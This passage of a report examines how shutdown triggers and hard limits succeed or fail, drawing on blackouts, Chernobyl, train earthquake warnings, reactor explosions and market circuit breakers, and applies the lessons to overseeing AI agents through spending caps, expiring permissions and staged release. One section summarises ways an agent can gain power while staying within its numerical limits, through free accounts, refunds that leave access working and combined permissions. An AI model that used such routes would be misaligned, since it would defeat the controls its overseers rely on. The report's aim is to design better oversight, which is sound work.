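| 1999 | 520 | 950 | 10,693 | 2.2 | worked |
| 2004 | 480 | 825 | 7,617 | 2.7 | worked |
| 2005 | 465 | 900 | 11,127 | 2.0 | worked |
| 2016 | 456 | 890 | 3,000 | 7.4 | too slow |

The formula overstates the 2016 rate somewhat, but it puts the three earlier events below 3 hertz per second. In AEMO's simulations, load shedding could reliably stop a fall in frequency up to that rate and would probably fail above 4 hertz per second. The 2016 event began with the smallest loss of generation of the four, but it was a sudden shock because the grid's frequency had become quicker to change while the trigger had stayed the same.

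A faster version of the same trigger would probably not have saved the grid. When AEMO simulated faster load shedding after the link had opened, the system still collapsed. Cutting off so many customers at once can push the voltage high enough to disconnect generators. A trigger that responded to the surge on the link could work, but it would have to shed load within about a tenth of a second, before the two grids separated.

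AEMO also limited the flow on the link so that losing it would not make the frequency fall faster than 3 hertz per second. This made the shock small enough for the existing trigger to handle. Wind farms raised their limits on voltage dips, and in March 2017 the turbines with the strictest old limits kept running through three severe faults in two seconds. AEMC's *SA black system review final report*, from the body that writes Australia's electricity market rules, lists later rules on inertia and emergency frequency control.

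A forecast might have justified limiting the flow beforehand. From early afternoon the weather bureau predicted gusts of up to 140 km/h, though nobody forecast the tornadoes. AEMO did not revisit its morning risk assessment, and later concluded that under its existing practices the new forecast would not have changed its actions. The bureau had warned of gusts above 90 km/h on 617 days since the start of 2006, or about one day in six, so limiting the flow at every such warning would have been expensive. It had warned of gusts above 124 km/h on only 29 days, so limiting the flow at that threshold seems more affordable.

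### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal began with rising voltage, but the automatic defences were designed mainly for falling frequency. This account comes from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full report.

| Time (pm) | Event |
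|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
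| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage, while generators can absorb it and bring the voltage down. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in proportion to the electricity they produced. When one disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plant tripped.

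The safety margin was very small because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that same level. Others were set to disconnect at even lower voltages than the rules permitted. *The Iberian Blackout*, a paper from November 2025, reports that grid operators could not see the high voltage at the substations that collect power from wind and solar farms, and that the grid collapsed about 30 seconds after the first generators disconnected.

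Load shedding started 22 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped, only once the frequency had fallen far enough to trigger it. Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss* reported from early data that the frequency fell to 48 hertz. Cutting off customers helps correct a power shortage, but it also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Bialek (2026) describes how this raised the voltage further and tripped more generators. The grid was already falling out of step by then, so load shedding probably hastened the collapse rather than causing it.

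Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its defences had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the expert panel, led by engineers from unaffected grid operators, also found that the defences had worked as designed. A more familiar problem had tested these defences in July 2021, when Spain and Portugal lost their connection to France while importing power. ACER's *Final report power system separation Iberia Continental Europe 24 July 2021* records that some customers lost supply, but the incident ranked one level below a blackout.

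Spain had equipment in 2025 that could have lowered the voltage, but at 12:32 only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity was connected. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand, and the 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first major trip were too short for them to decide and act. The panel recommended automatic switching.

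More inertia would not have prevented the loss of step, according to the panel's simulations. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, also says that a lack of inertia did not cause the collapse. Extra inertia, which could have given South Australia's trigger more time, would therefore not have prevented the collapse in Spain.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. Voltages had varied more than usual since the morning, and power had oscillated across the grid twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors when the voltage fell during the oscillations. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided, and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts.

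The official incident scale would not have counted the voltage rise in Spain as a violation either. The voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, according to the extract in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The scale is meant for reporting incidents, not stopping them, but a shutdown trigger with the same waiting period would have missed the whole event.

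### Chernobyl's shutdown system

At 1:23:40 am on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button of reactor 4. The control rods needed 18 to 20 seconds to move fully into the core. About three seconds after the operators pressed the button, alarms indicated that power was too high and rising too fast. At about nine seconds, another alarm indicated rising pressure in the space around the fuel channels, a sign that channels had ruptured. The rods jammed partway down, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

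The shutdown at Chernobyl was too slow, and it began by increasing the reaction in part of the core. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains the increase. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Most of Chernobyl's rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it.

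Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. As the rods came down, their graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rods arrived, an effect engineers call an addition of reactivity. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to move through the water, and the power alarms began at that point.

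The effect was dangerous that night because nearly all the rods were raised, so many of them added reactivity at once. The reactor was also unstable at low power. In most reactors, boiling in the cooling water reduces the reaction, but in this design boiling increased the reaction. The initial surge therefore boiled more water, which increased the power further.

Engineers had discovered the graphite effect during tests in 1983, but the planned changes to the rods had not been made at Chernobyl. After the accident, the operators of similar reactors modified the rods to remove the effect and cut the normal insertion time to about 12 seconds. They also added a separate fast shutdown system that took about 2.5 seconds. Speeding up the old rods without modifying them would have been risky, because they would also have added reactivity faster.

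A trigger based on the control rod margin could have acted earlier at Chernobyl. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods to remain in the core, and calculations put the figure at about eight shortly before the accident. INSAG-7 criticised the design because this margin was not connected to the automatic protection system and operators could not easily read it. No recorded alarm explains why the operators pressed the emergency stop button when they did. By then, the reactor was in a state in which an emergency stop could help to destroy it.

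### Earthquake warning for high-speed trains

Japan's high-speed railways use a trigger that detects an earthquake before the strongest shaking reaches the trains. An earthquake sends out fast, weak P waves, followed by slower S waves that do most of the damage. When a sensor detects dangerous motion, the system cuts power to the line. The design is default-off, so trains brake automatically when they lose power.

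On 23 October 2004, an earthquake struck Niigata Prefecture close to a train travelling at about 200 km/h. The early warning system applied the brakes, but strong shaking arrived within seconds, and eight of the train's ten cars derailed. The train ran on for about 1.6 kilometres before it stopped. None of the roughly 150 people on board was injured.

The far larger earthquake of 11 March 2011 began offshore, and a sensor on the coast picked it up before the shaking reached most of the railway. Trains started braking about 9 to 12 seconds before the first shaking reached them and about 70 seconds before the strongest. No high-speed train carrying passengers derailed, but an empty train on a test run derailed near Sendai.

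A simple calculation shows why distance matters so much. Suppose a railway is 20 km from the epicentre and a sensor is 10 km from it. P waves travel at 6 km per second, S waves at 3.5 km per second, and the system takes 2 seconds to process the signal:

S waves reach the railway: 20 ÷ 3.5 = 5.7 seconds

warning reaches the railway: 10 ÷ 6 + 2 = 3.7 seconds

lead time = 5.7 − 3.7 = about 2 seconds

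The S waves cover 12.8 km in those 3.7 seconds, so any track within that distance of the epicentre gets no warning. Cutting the processing time to 1 second would shrink this blind zone to about 9 km. Even a sensor at the epicentre would leave a blind zone of 7 km if processing took 2 seconds. The calculation ignores the depth of the earthquake, which also delays the waves.

If a train slows by 2.5 km/h every second, a plausible figure for emergency braking, it needs 80 seconds to stop from 200 km/h and 108 seconds from 270 km/h. The next table compares these stopping times with the other cases.

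| Case | Available time | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, load shedding | 0.33 seconds from 49 to 47 hertz | 0.15–0.25 seconds per block, with later starts for lower set points | too late for most blocks |
| Spain, reactors switched by hand | 57 seconds from rising voltage to first major trip | longer than 57 seconds | too late |
| Spain and Portugal, load shedding | 5 seconds from first activation to collapse | started within that time | raised the voltage further |
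| Chernobyl, control rods | about 3 seconds to the power alarms, 9 to signs of rupture | 18–20 seconds | too late, and added reactivity first |
| Train at 200 km/h, 20 km from an epicentre | about 2 seconds | 80 seconds | too late for a full stop |
| Train at 270 km/h in 2011 | about 70 seconds to the strongest shaking | 108 seconds | too late for a full stop |

### Why partial braking still helps

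By this calculation, a train at full speed in 2011 would still have been moving at about 95 km/h when the strongest shaking arrived. Slowing from 270 km/h would have removed 88% of its kinetic energy. A slower train is less dangerous if it derails, covers less track during the shaking, and is more likely to stop before it reaches a damaged bridge or tunnel.

With two seconds of warning, a train at 200 km/h would slow only to 195 km/h, losing about 5% of its kinetic energy, and perhaps less because brakes take a moment to reach full force. Trains this close to an earthquake need protection that works without a warning. After 2004, the railway fitted guides beneath its trains to keep them close to the rails if they derail.

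Partial braking is worthwhile because each second of it slows the train. At Chernobyl, the first few seconds of control rod movement could instead increase the power. A designer who expects a trigger to run out of time therefore needs to know what state the system will be in if the shutdown is only partly complete.

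## When do hard limits work better?

A hard limit is a fixed bound on a quantity or an action, and it needs no forecast. It works better than a forecasting trigger when danger can arrive without warning, provided the designer can measure what does the harm and cap how far it moves in one step. The limit must also be set well below the harmful level, because the danger keeps growing while the shutdown trigger responds.

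### Where the limit has to sit

Suppose a trigger fires when a running total reaches a limit, L. The total may be just under L when the next step arrives, so that step can carry it past L by almost the size of the largest single step, J. The total then keeps growing until the trigger has detected the crossing and stopped the system. If this takes time T and the fastest credible growth is v, the total can grow by another vT. To keep it from passing the harmful level, H, the designer needs:

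L ≤ H − vT − J

Take an AI agent that makes payments for a company. Harm begins at $100,000, spending can reach $500 a second, a stop takes 60 seconds and one payment can be as large as $20,000:

L ≤ 100,000 − (500 × 60) − 20,000 = $50,000

The calculation assumes that $500 a second covers everything the agent pays after crossing the limit. If the agent could send three $20,000 payments at the same instant, J would be $60,000 and the limit would have to be $10,000 or less.

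Factories use a similar rule to protect workers' hands. A light curtain stops a power press when a hand breaks its beam. The *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, gives the minimum distance between curtain and press as 63 inches per second, a standard hand speed, multiplied by the stopping time. A stricter industry version adds the response times of the sensor and controls and an allowance for worn brakes to the stopping time, then adds a fixed distance for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the sensor detects it. If the times total 0.35 seconds and the fixed distance is 3 inches, the curtain must be at least 25 inches from the press.

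The fixed distance corresponds to J, and the payments example shows why J needs an upper bound. With J at $70,000, the highest safe limit is zero. If single payments have no cap, one payment of $150,000 can take the total from nothing to well past the harmful level. No limit on the running total is low enough to prevent this, because even a one-dollar limit would trigger only after the money had gone.

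### Checking each action first

A cap on single actions avoids the problem because the check comes before the action. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that adds each requested amount to the day's spending and blocks the request if the sum exceeds the daily budget. With a $100,000 budget, it would block a $150,000 request. If every payment has to pass such a check, vT and J drop out of the formula, and the budget can equal the harmful level.

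A hard spending limit only works if the system can't approve simultaneous requests against the same balance. Suppose an agent has $10,000 left and sends two $8,000 requests at the same moment. If the system checks each against the full $10,000, both pass and the agent overspends by $6,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of payment rules for agents, therefore checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, without processing any other request in between. *TrustBound* (2026) goes further and makes an agent's coordinator claim a task's allowance before any work starts. If someone later cancels a $300 allowance that the agent has already claimed, the $300 stays reserved because a payment may be on its way.

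The check is also software and can have bugs. *Concordat* (2026) describes a tool in which one agent can hand part of its budget to another. An earlier version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could use a transfer to increase its own budget. The same version let agents keep running after they had spent their dollar budget. The developers have fixed both bugs.

The cost of some actions is unknown until they finish. For instance, an AI model's answer costs more the longer it is. *Concordat* limits the length of the next answer to what the remaining budget can cover, which bounds J in advance. Cloud companies that bill afterwards have to leave a safety buffer instead. Google Cloud offers spend caps that block new requests to an AI service but let requests already under way finish. It warns that the caps do not act instantly and advises customers to set them slightly below their true limit.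 Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* gives similar advice for a method that cuts off a whole project.

How much lower the cap should be set depends on the delay before it takes effect. CFOtech Australia reports that the caps should take effect within minutes for AI services, whereas some cloud billing takes hours to reconcile. A faulty program that spends $200 a minute would overshoot the cap by $1,000 if the cap took five minutes to take effect, and by $60,000 if it relied on billing data that was five hours old.

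### Rate limits

A rate limit slows a process until a trigger can keep up with it. Rearranging the formula gives the fastest safe rate:

v ≤ (H − L − J) ÷ T

Suppose the company wants a person to decide whether to stop the payments agent, and the decision takes ten minutes. At $500 a second, the agent could spend another $300,000 in that time, so no limit would be low enough. With the limit at $50,000 and single payments capped at $20,000, the company would have to slow the agent to $50 a second.

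The rate limit and the trigger depend on each other. Even when limited to $50 a second, an agent reaches $100,000 in about 33 minutes if nobody stops it.

South Australia's grid operator used this approach after the 2016 blackout, when it limited the flow on the link to Victoria so that load shedding could keep up. The moving price bands on American shares work similarly. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the bands for most shares as 5% or 10% either side of the prices of the previous five minutes. With these bands, a share can still lose half its value in a day, but not in a few seconds.

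In a chemical reactor, the rate limit can be how fast operators add ingredients. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Synthron Case Study* (2007) describes a North Carolina plant that received an order for slightly more of a paint additive than its usual recipe made. Managers put all the extra monomer, the ingredient that reacts, into the first load. This more than doubled the rate at which the reaction released energy, and the cooling system could not remove the heat fast enough. Adding the extra monomer in small portions would have kept the rate down, as long as each portion reacted before the next went in.

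### Permissions that expire

A default-off system stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Japan's high-speed trains, which brake when they lose power, follow this principle. An overseer could give an AI agent short-lived permission to run and renew it only while everything looks normal.

Suppose each permission lasts 30 seconds from the moment it arrives, messages take up to 2 seconds, and the agent needs 5 seconds to finish what it is doing. The overseer renews every 10 seconds. The worst case is a fault that begins just after the overseer has sent a renewal:

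longest overrun = 30 + 2 + 5 = 37 seconds

At $500 a second, 37 seconds of unwanted spending comes to $18,500, plus up to $20,000 for a single large payment. Each renewal at which the overseer misses the fault adds another 10 seconds.

Permissions that expire are most useful when communication breaks down. The agent stops within 37 seconds if renewals get lost or the overseer's own computer crashes, whereas it would carry on indefinitely if an ordinary stop command got lost. The drawback is more false trips. This agent would keep running after one lost renewal but might stop after two in a row, and a shorter permission would reduce the overrun but make such stops more common.

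An expiring permission stops payments by default only if no other active permission allows them. *AESP* allows temporary permissions alongside a permanent one, and approves a payment if any active permission allows it. When a temporary permission expires, the agent can therefore keep paying within the terms of the permanent one. For the same reason, a strict temporary permission would not restrain an agent whose permanent permission is loose.

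### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a faulty version would harm 1,000 people an hour if everyone had it, the developer needs 20 reports to recognise the fault, and withdrawing the version takes an hour. If every harmed person reports it at once, a full release produces the 20 reports in just over a minute and harms about 1,020 people in total. A release to 1% of users takes two hours to produce 20 reports but harms only about 30.

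The smaller release does not reduce the number of people harmed before anyone recognises the fault, which is still 20. It reduces the number harmed during the withdrawal, so it helps most when the withdrawal is slow. The first stage can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 100,000 and the first stage includes 10,000 users, there is about a 10% chance that it affects any of them. A fault that depends on a date, or on everyone using the new version at once, could stay hidden throughout the first stage.

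A small share of the system can also do a large share of the harm. At Knight Capital, one faulty server out of eight sent millions of orders. Staged release would need a cap on what each server or user can do, so that a release to 1% of users carries roughly 1% of the risk.

### Limits built into the physics

Some systems slow themselves down as they approach danger, so they respond very quickly. The best-known example is the fuel of TRIGA research reactors, which combines uranium with zirconium hydride. When the fuel heats up, its hydrogen passes energy to the neutrons. Faster neutrons are less likely to split uranium atoms, so the reaction weakens. Because the fuel itself responds to the heat it produces, nothing has to measure a temperature or move a rod.

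Simnad, Foushee and West (1976) explain that TRIGA's designers wanted a core that could survive the worst possible step, in which all the excess reactivity entered at once. Reactivity measures how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow, and excess reactivity is the amount available beyond what a steady reaction needs. The rising fuel temperature was meant to end the power surge before it did any damage. In its training material, the IAEA bases its case for TRIGA's safety on experiments in Idaho and San Diego, and points out that the effect does not depend on external controls. At Chernobyl, by contrast, boiling water strengthened the reaction.

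Even TRIGA's protection depends on a cap on J. It covers only the excess reactivity the core was designed to hold, so operators still have to control how much fuel they load.

### A limit set too high

T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a large pressurised reactor. The reactor's hard limit was a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts at a set pressure to let gas escape, but a disk of any size would have been too late. The reactor exploded on 19 December 2007, killing four people and injuring 32.

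According to CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the reactor's rupture disk would burst at 400 pounds per square inch (psi), which was 200 psi below the reactor's rated maximum. When the investigators had a laboratory heat T2's recipe in a sealed container, they found two reactions. The first, at about 350°F, was the one T2 intended. The second began above 390°F, when the sodium in the mixture reacted with the solvent, and it raised the pressure by about 32,000 psi per minute. At that rate, the pressure goes from 400 to 600 psi in less than 0.4 seconds.

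The CSB concluded that a vent of any size that opened at 400 psi was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have opened during the first reaction. Solvent and unreacted ingredients would then have boiled off, taking heat with them, and the second reaction might never have started. For setting the limit, H was therefore the start of the second reaction, regardless of how strong the steel was.

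T2 could not have worked out from its own data how fast the pressure could rise, because the co-owner who developed the recipe had never let a laboratory test go above 380°F, just below the temperature where the second reaction begins. An estimate of the fastest credible growth has to come from tests of abnormal conditions, because normal ones may never reveal it.

T2 normally held the pressure at 50 psi during this step, so a disk with the lower setting of 75 psi would probably have burst more often, and each burst could have ruined a batch.

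### The cost in useful work

A common objection to hard limits is that they stop harmless activity. The payments agent has to halt at $50,000 even if every payment is legitimate, and the cap blocks a genuine invoice for $30,000. A designer can recover much of this lost activity by improving the other terms in the formula.

| Payments agent | Highest safe limit |
|---|---|
| As described | $50,000 |
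| Single payments capped at $5,000 | $65,000 |
| Spending capped at $100 a second | $74,000 |
| Stop takes 10 seconds | $75,000 |
| All three changes | $94,000 |
| Single payments of up to $80,000 | none |

For the occasional large invoice, the cap can send the request to a person instead of refusing it. *Concordat* includes a type of step that the AI model can request but only a designated approver can authorise. Waiting for the approver brings back a human delay, but the money doesn't move during that time.

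Limits can also become too strict as conditions change. When American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, they set the first at a 250-point fall in the Dow, which was then 12%. The MWCB Working Group recounts that by January 1997 they had to raise it to 350 points, which was still only about 5.4%, while 250 points would have been less than 4%. When the first halt came that October, the market was down 4.54%, a fall it had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentage-based limits, which they now recalculate every day.

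### Quantities nobody thought to bound

A spending limit does not prevent harm that costs no money. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways for an agent to gain power while staying within every numerical limit. The agent can open a free account. It can buy access to a service and get a refund, which restores the budget but may leave the password working. It can also acquire two permissions that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as the ability to add new suppliers and the ability to pay them.

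One response, which the paper proposes, is to check what the agent could do with a new resource before letting it use that resource. Another is to list the permitted actions and block everything else, including actions nobody considered. *AESP* also requires a person to approve any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

These replies are only partly convincing. Someone still has to foresee what the permitted actions could do in combination, and the original list of limits fell short on this. The trigger in Credit Suisse's bonds had the same weakness because it set a limit only on capital. A hard limit therefore works best when harm can occur only through one measurable channel, as with payments, and less well when the same harm can occur in many ways.

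### Rushing to act before the limit

People who know a limit is close may rush to act before it takes effect, and so trigger it. In financial markets this is called the magnet effect. For example, an investor who planned to sell over several hours may sell everything at once if a trading halt seems likely.

China's stock market circuit breaker of January 2016 is the most cited case. From the start of that year, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the timeline for the two days the circuit breaker tripped.

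| Date | 5% halt | Trading resumes | 7% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 pm | 1:27 pm | 1:33 pm |
| 7 January | 9:42 am | 9:57 am | 9:58 am |

On the second day, investors could trade for less than 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that share prices in Shanghai had fallen 12% since the end of December. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that a spokesman for the regulator denied the mechanism was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

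Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect with second-by-second prices of share-index futures. As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further falls did not, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Traders also wanted to trade more urgently, while the supply of offers stayed flat. In a comparison period without the rule, the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt. Jumps in that period did not clearly depend on how close the index was to where the threshold would have been. This comparison supports a magnet effect, but it is based on only two crashes.

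Other research on the same events is mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, for a small group of shares near their own daily price ceilings, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold by one measure as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. But Sifat and Mohamad's table includes two studies of the 2016 breaker, and only one found a magnet effect.

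Sifat and Mohamad's survey covers 33 studies from around the world, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. A few found the opposite, with prices moving away from the limit. Most of the studies concern limits on individual shares or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. Sifat and Mohamad consider the question unsettled, partly because researchers can seldom see what would have happened without the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) has since added a model in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold, along with market data that support it.

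The main evidence against a magnet effect comes from the American trading halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of one at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On 11 March the index fell just over 6% but no further. On 16 March it fell more than 12% after a first halt but never reached 13%. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has not come near. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, but the public price record fits their account.

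The difference between the two countries may come from how far apart their thresholds are. In China, only two percentage points separated the first halt from closure for the day, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. In the United States, the gap is 13 points. The American thresholds of 1997 were also close together, and the working group notes that this may have added to the selling.

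A wider gap is therefore one remedy. Another is to base the threshold on something other than the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a mathematical model that halting trade at a set level of volatility reduces the magnet effect.

The objection does not apply to hot fuel or rising pressure, which can't anticipate a limit. Where people can anticipate one, the designer should set v to the rate expected when they rush to act before it. If staff expected the payments agent to stop and rushed their requests through, doubling its spending to $1,000 a second, the highest safe limit would fall from $50,000 to $20,000.

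## What do fast-acting triggers gain, and what harm can they do?

A faster trigger gives danger less time to grow, so it can handle shocks that develop too quickly for a slower one. But it acts on less evidence, so it usually causes more false trips. Fast triggers can also spread a disturbance if many of them respond to it at once, as happened on the British power grid in 2019. Fast triggers also slowed a recovery on American stock exchanges in 2015.

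### How to make a trigger fast

Explosion suppression systems, which protect equipment such as flour mills, work in milliseconds. A flame in a cloud of dust starts small, and a detector on the vessel wall registers the first slight rise in pressure. A controller then opens canisters that spray powder inside, putting out the flame before the pressure can burst the vessel.

If the flame spreads at a steady speed in all directions, the pressure grows roughly with the cube of time. Suppose an explosion would reach its full pressure of 8 bar after 120 milliseconds, and the system needs 30 milliseconds after detection to put out the flame.

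| Detector set at | Detection | Flame out | Pressure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bar | 22 ms | 52 ms | 0.65 bar |
| 0.5 bar | 48 ms | 78 ms | 2.2 bar |
| 2 bar | 76 ms | 106 ms | 5.5 bar |

A vessel that can withstand 1 bar would survive only with the most sensitive detector. It also helps that the detector is close to the flame, the canisters are already on the vessel, and nobody has to approve the discharge.

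A threshold of 0.05 bar would cause false trips wherever the pressure normally varies by more than that. Some detectors therefore respond to how fast the pressure is rising, because pressure changes much more slowly in normal operation than in an explosion.

A rate-of-change trigger can also act before a quantity reaches its alarm level. If the gas in the chemical plant's compressor heats by 40°C per minute from its normal 62°C, the 80°C alarm sounds after 27 seconds. A trigger that compares readings three seconds apart and acts at 20°C per minute would respond within about three seconds. It would miss heating at 1°C per minute, so it needs an ordinary threshold alongside it, much like detection schemes that pair CUSUM with a fixed limit.

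Measuring a rate also magnifies random error:

error in the rate = √2 × error in one reading ÷ time between readings

If single temperature readings typically scatter by 0.2°C, a rate calculated from two readings three seconds apart scatters by about 6°C per minute. With readings 0.3 seconds apart, the rate scatters by 57°C per minute, and the trigger would trip constantly on a healthy compressor.

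A trigger that acts locally saves the time needed to send a signal and wait for a reply. A relay at a small generator can measure the grid's frequency and disconnect the generator at once, but it has no information about how many other relays are doing the same.

### When is a stop worth a false trip?

Suppose a company runs one million AI agent sessions a day, and one in 100,000 is dangerous. If a trigger stops 0.1% of the safe sessions, it makes about 1,000 false stops a day and at most 10 correct ones. About 99% of its stops are needless, even though it rarely stops a safe session.

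That can still be a good bargain. Stopping is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability of danger once the trigger has fired, H is the harm a stop would avoid, and C is the cost of a needless stop. If p is 1% and C is $5 of lost work, stopping is worthwhile when H is more than about $500.

H includes only the harm still to come when the stop takes effect, so a faster trigger raises H, but it usually lowers p. Suppose a fast trigger stops all ten dangerous sessions after 1% of the harm has occurred, but also makes 1,000 false stops. A slower trigger that waits for more evidence stops the same ten sessions after 60% of the harm has occurred and makes only 40 false stops.

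| Harm per dangerous session if nothing stops it | Daily benefit of the fast trigger | Daily benefit of the slow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$50 | $1,800 |
| $10,000 | $94,000 | $39,800 |

The slow trigger is better for small harms, and the fast one is better for large ones.

False-trip rates can also be misleading if they are given per check rather than per session. If a trigger checks each of 100 actions in a session, it can falsely stop only about one action in 100,000 to keep the rate per session at 0.1%.

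The calculation assumes that each needless shutdown does the same harm, however many happen at once. On a power grid, the harm from disconnecting one more generator depends on how many are already disconnected.

### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

Many small British generators had relays that disconnected them when the grid's frequency changed quickly. A rapid change can mean that a generator has been cut off from the national grid and is feeding an isolated local network, which is unsafe. But the frequency also changes quickly when the whole country suddenly loses a lot of power, and the grid then needs every generator it has.

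Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), from the energy regulator, sets out what happened after lightning struck a transmission line.

| Time after the strike | Event |
|---|---|
| under 0.1 seconds | The line's protection clears the fault, but about 150 MW of small generators disconnect |
| about 1 second | The Hornsea 1 wind farm has lost 737 MW and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station 244 MW |
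| shortly after | Frequency falls faster than 0.125 hertz per second, and relays disconnect another 350–430 MW |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 hertz |
| about 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down, removing 210 MW |
| soon after | At 49 hertz, about 200 MW more disconnects; at 48.8 hertz, load shedding starts |
| 5 minutes | Frequency is back at 50 hertz |

Load shedding cut off 1.15 million customers, and all had power again within 45 minutes. Ofgem puts the disconnected demand at 892 MW, while the UK government's *GB Power System* (2019) gives about 973 MW.

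About 1,130 MW disappeared in the first second, more than the 1,000 MW loss the grid operator held reserves for, so the relays didn't start the problem. But Ofgem considers that the relays tripped the 350–430 MW unnecessarily, and without those trips the reserves might have kept the frequency above 49 hertz. They had done so with about 1,500 MW missing, and only roughly 1,400 MW would have been missing after the gas turbine shut down if the relays hadn't tripped. This estimate is rough because the reserves' output and customers' demand were changing at the same time.

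The load shedding also disconnected generators, which offset part of its benefit. The national grid's load fell by only 350 MW, which implies that about 550 MW of small generators were lost at the same moment. Some of the disconnected generators were there to provide emergency reserves.

The industry was already replacing the sensitive settings. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021) describes a programme to raise the threshold from 0.125 to 1 hertz per second, or 0.5 for thermal generators. FH Publishing reported that the programme was due to finish only in 2022, and Ofgem recommended a review of the timetable. On a grid with the same inertia, it would take a sudden loss eight times as large to trip a relay at 1 hertz per second as at 0.125.

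A less sensitive relay may take longer to detect a generator that really is cut off. The risk is greatest when local supply and demand match, because the frequency then barely changes. But a small isolated network usually has little inertia, so its frequency tends to change much faster than the national grid's. The higher threshold therefore seems a reasonable trade-off.

### The US trading halts of 24 August 2015

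The trading pauses of 24 August 2015 mostly affected exchange-traded products, which are mainly funds that trade like shares. SEC staff studied the day in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the study's summary. American markets opened that Monday amid a global sell-off. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500, was down 7.8% at 9:35 am but had risen past its opening price by 9:40.

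The pauses came from the moving price bands that exchanges had adopted after the 2010 flash crash. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) gives the official count of 1,278 pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Four in five exchange-traded products had no pause. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 had at least one pause. Fifty of those had more than four, and one had 11.

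Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of buy and sell offers. The pauses did not cause the first plunge in prices. Part of the harm came during the recovery, because a sharp rise in price could also trigger a pause.

NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, also limited how far a price could move when trading resumed. For a fund trading above $50, the limit was 1%. If a fund had last traded at $80 but its holdings were worth $100, it could reopen at no more than $80.80. Buyers would then push the price up quickly and could set off another pause. FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that the SEC's staff found these limits had restricted how quickly funds could rebound.

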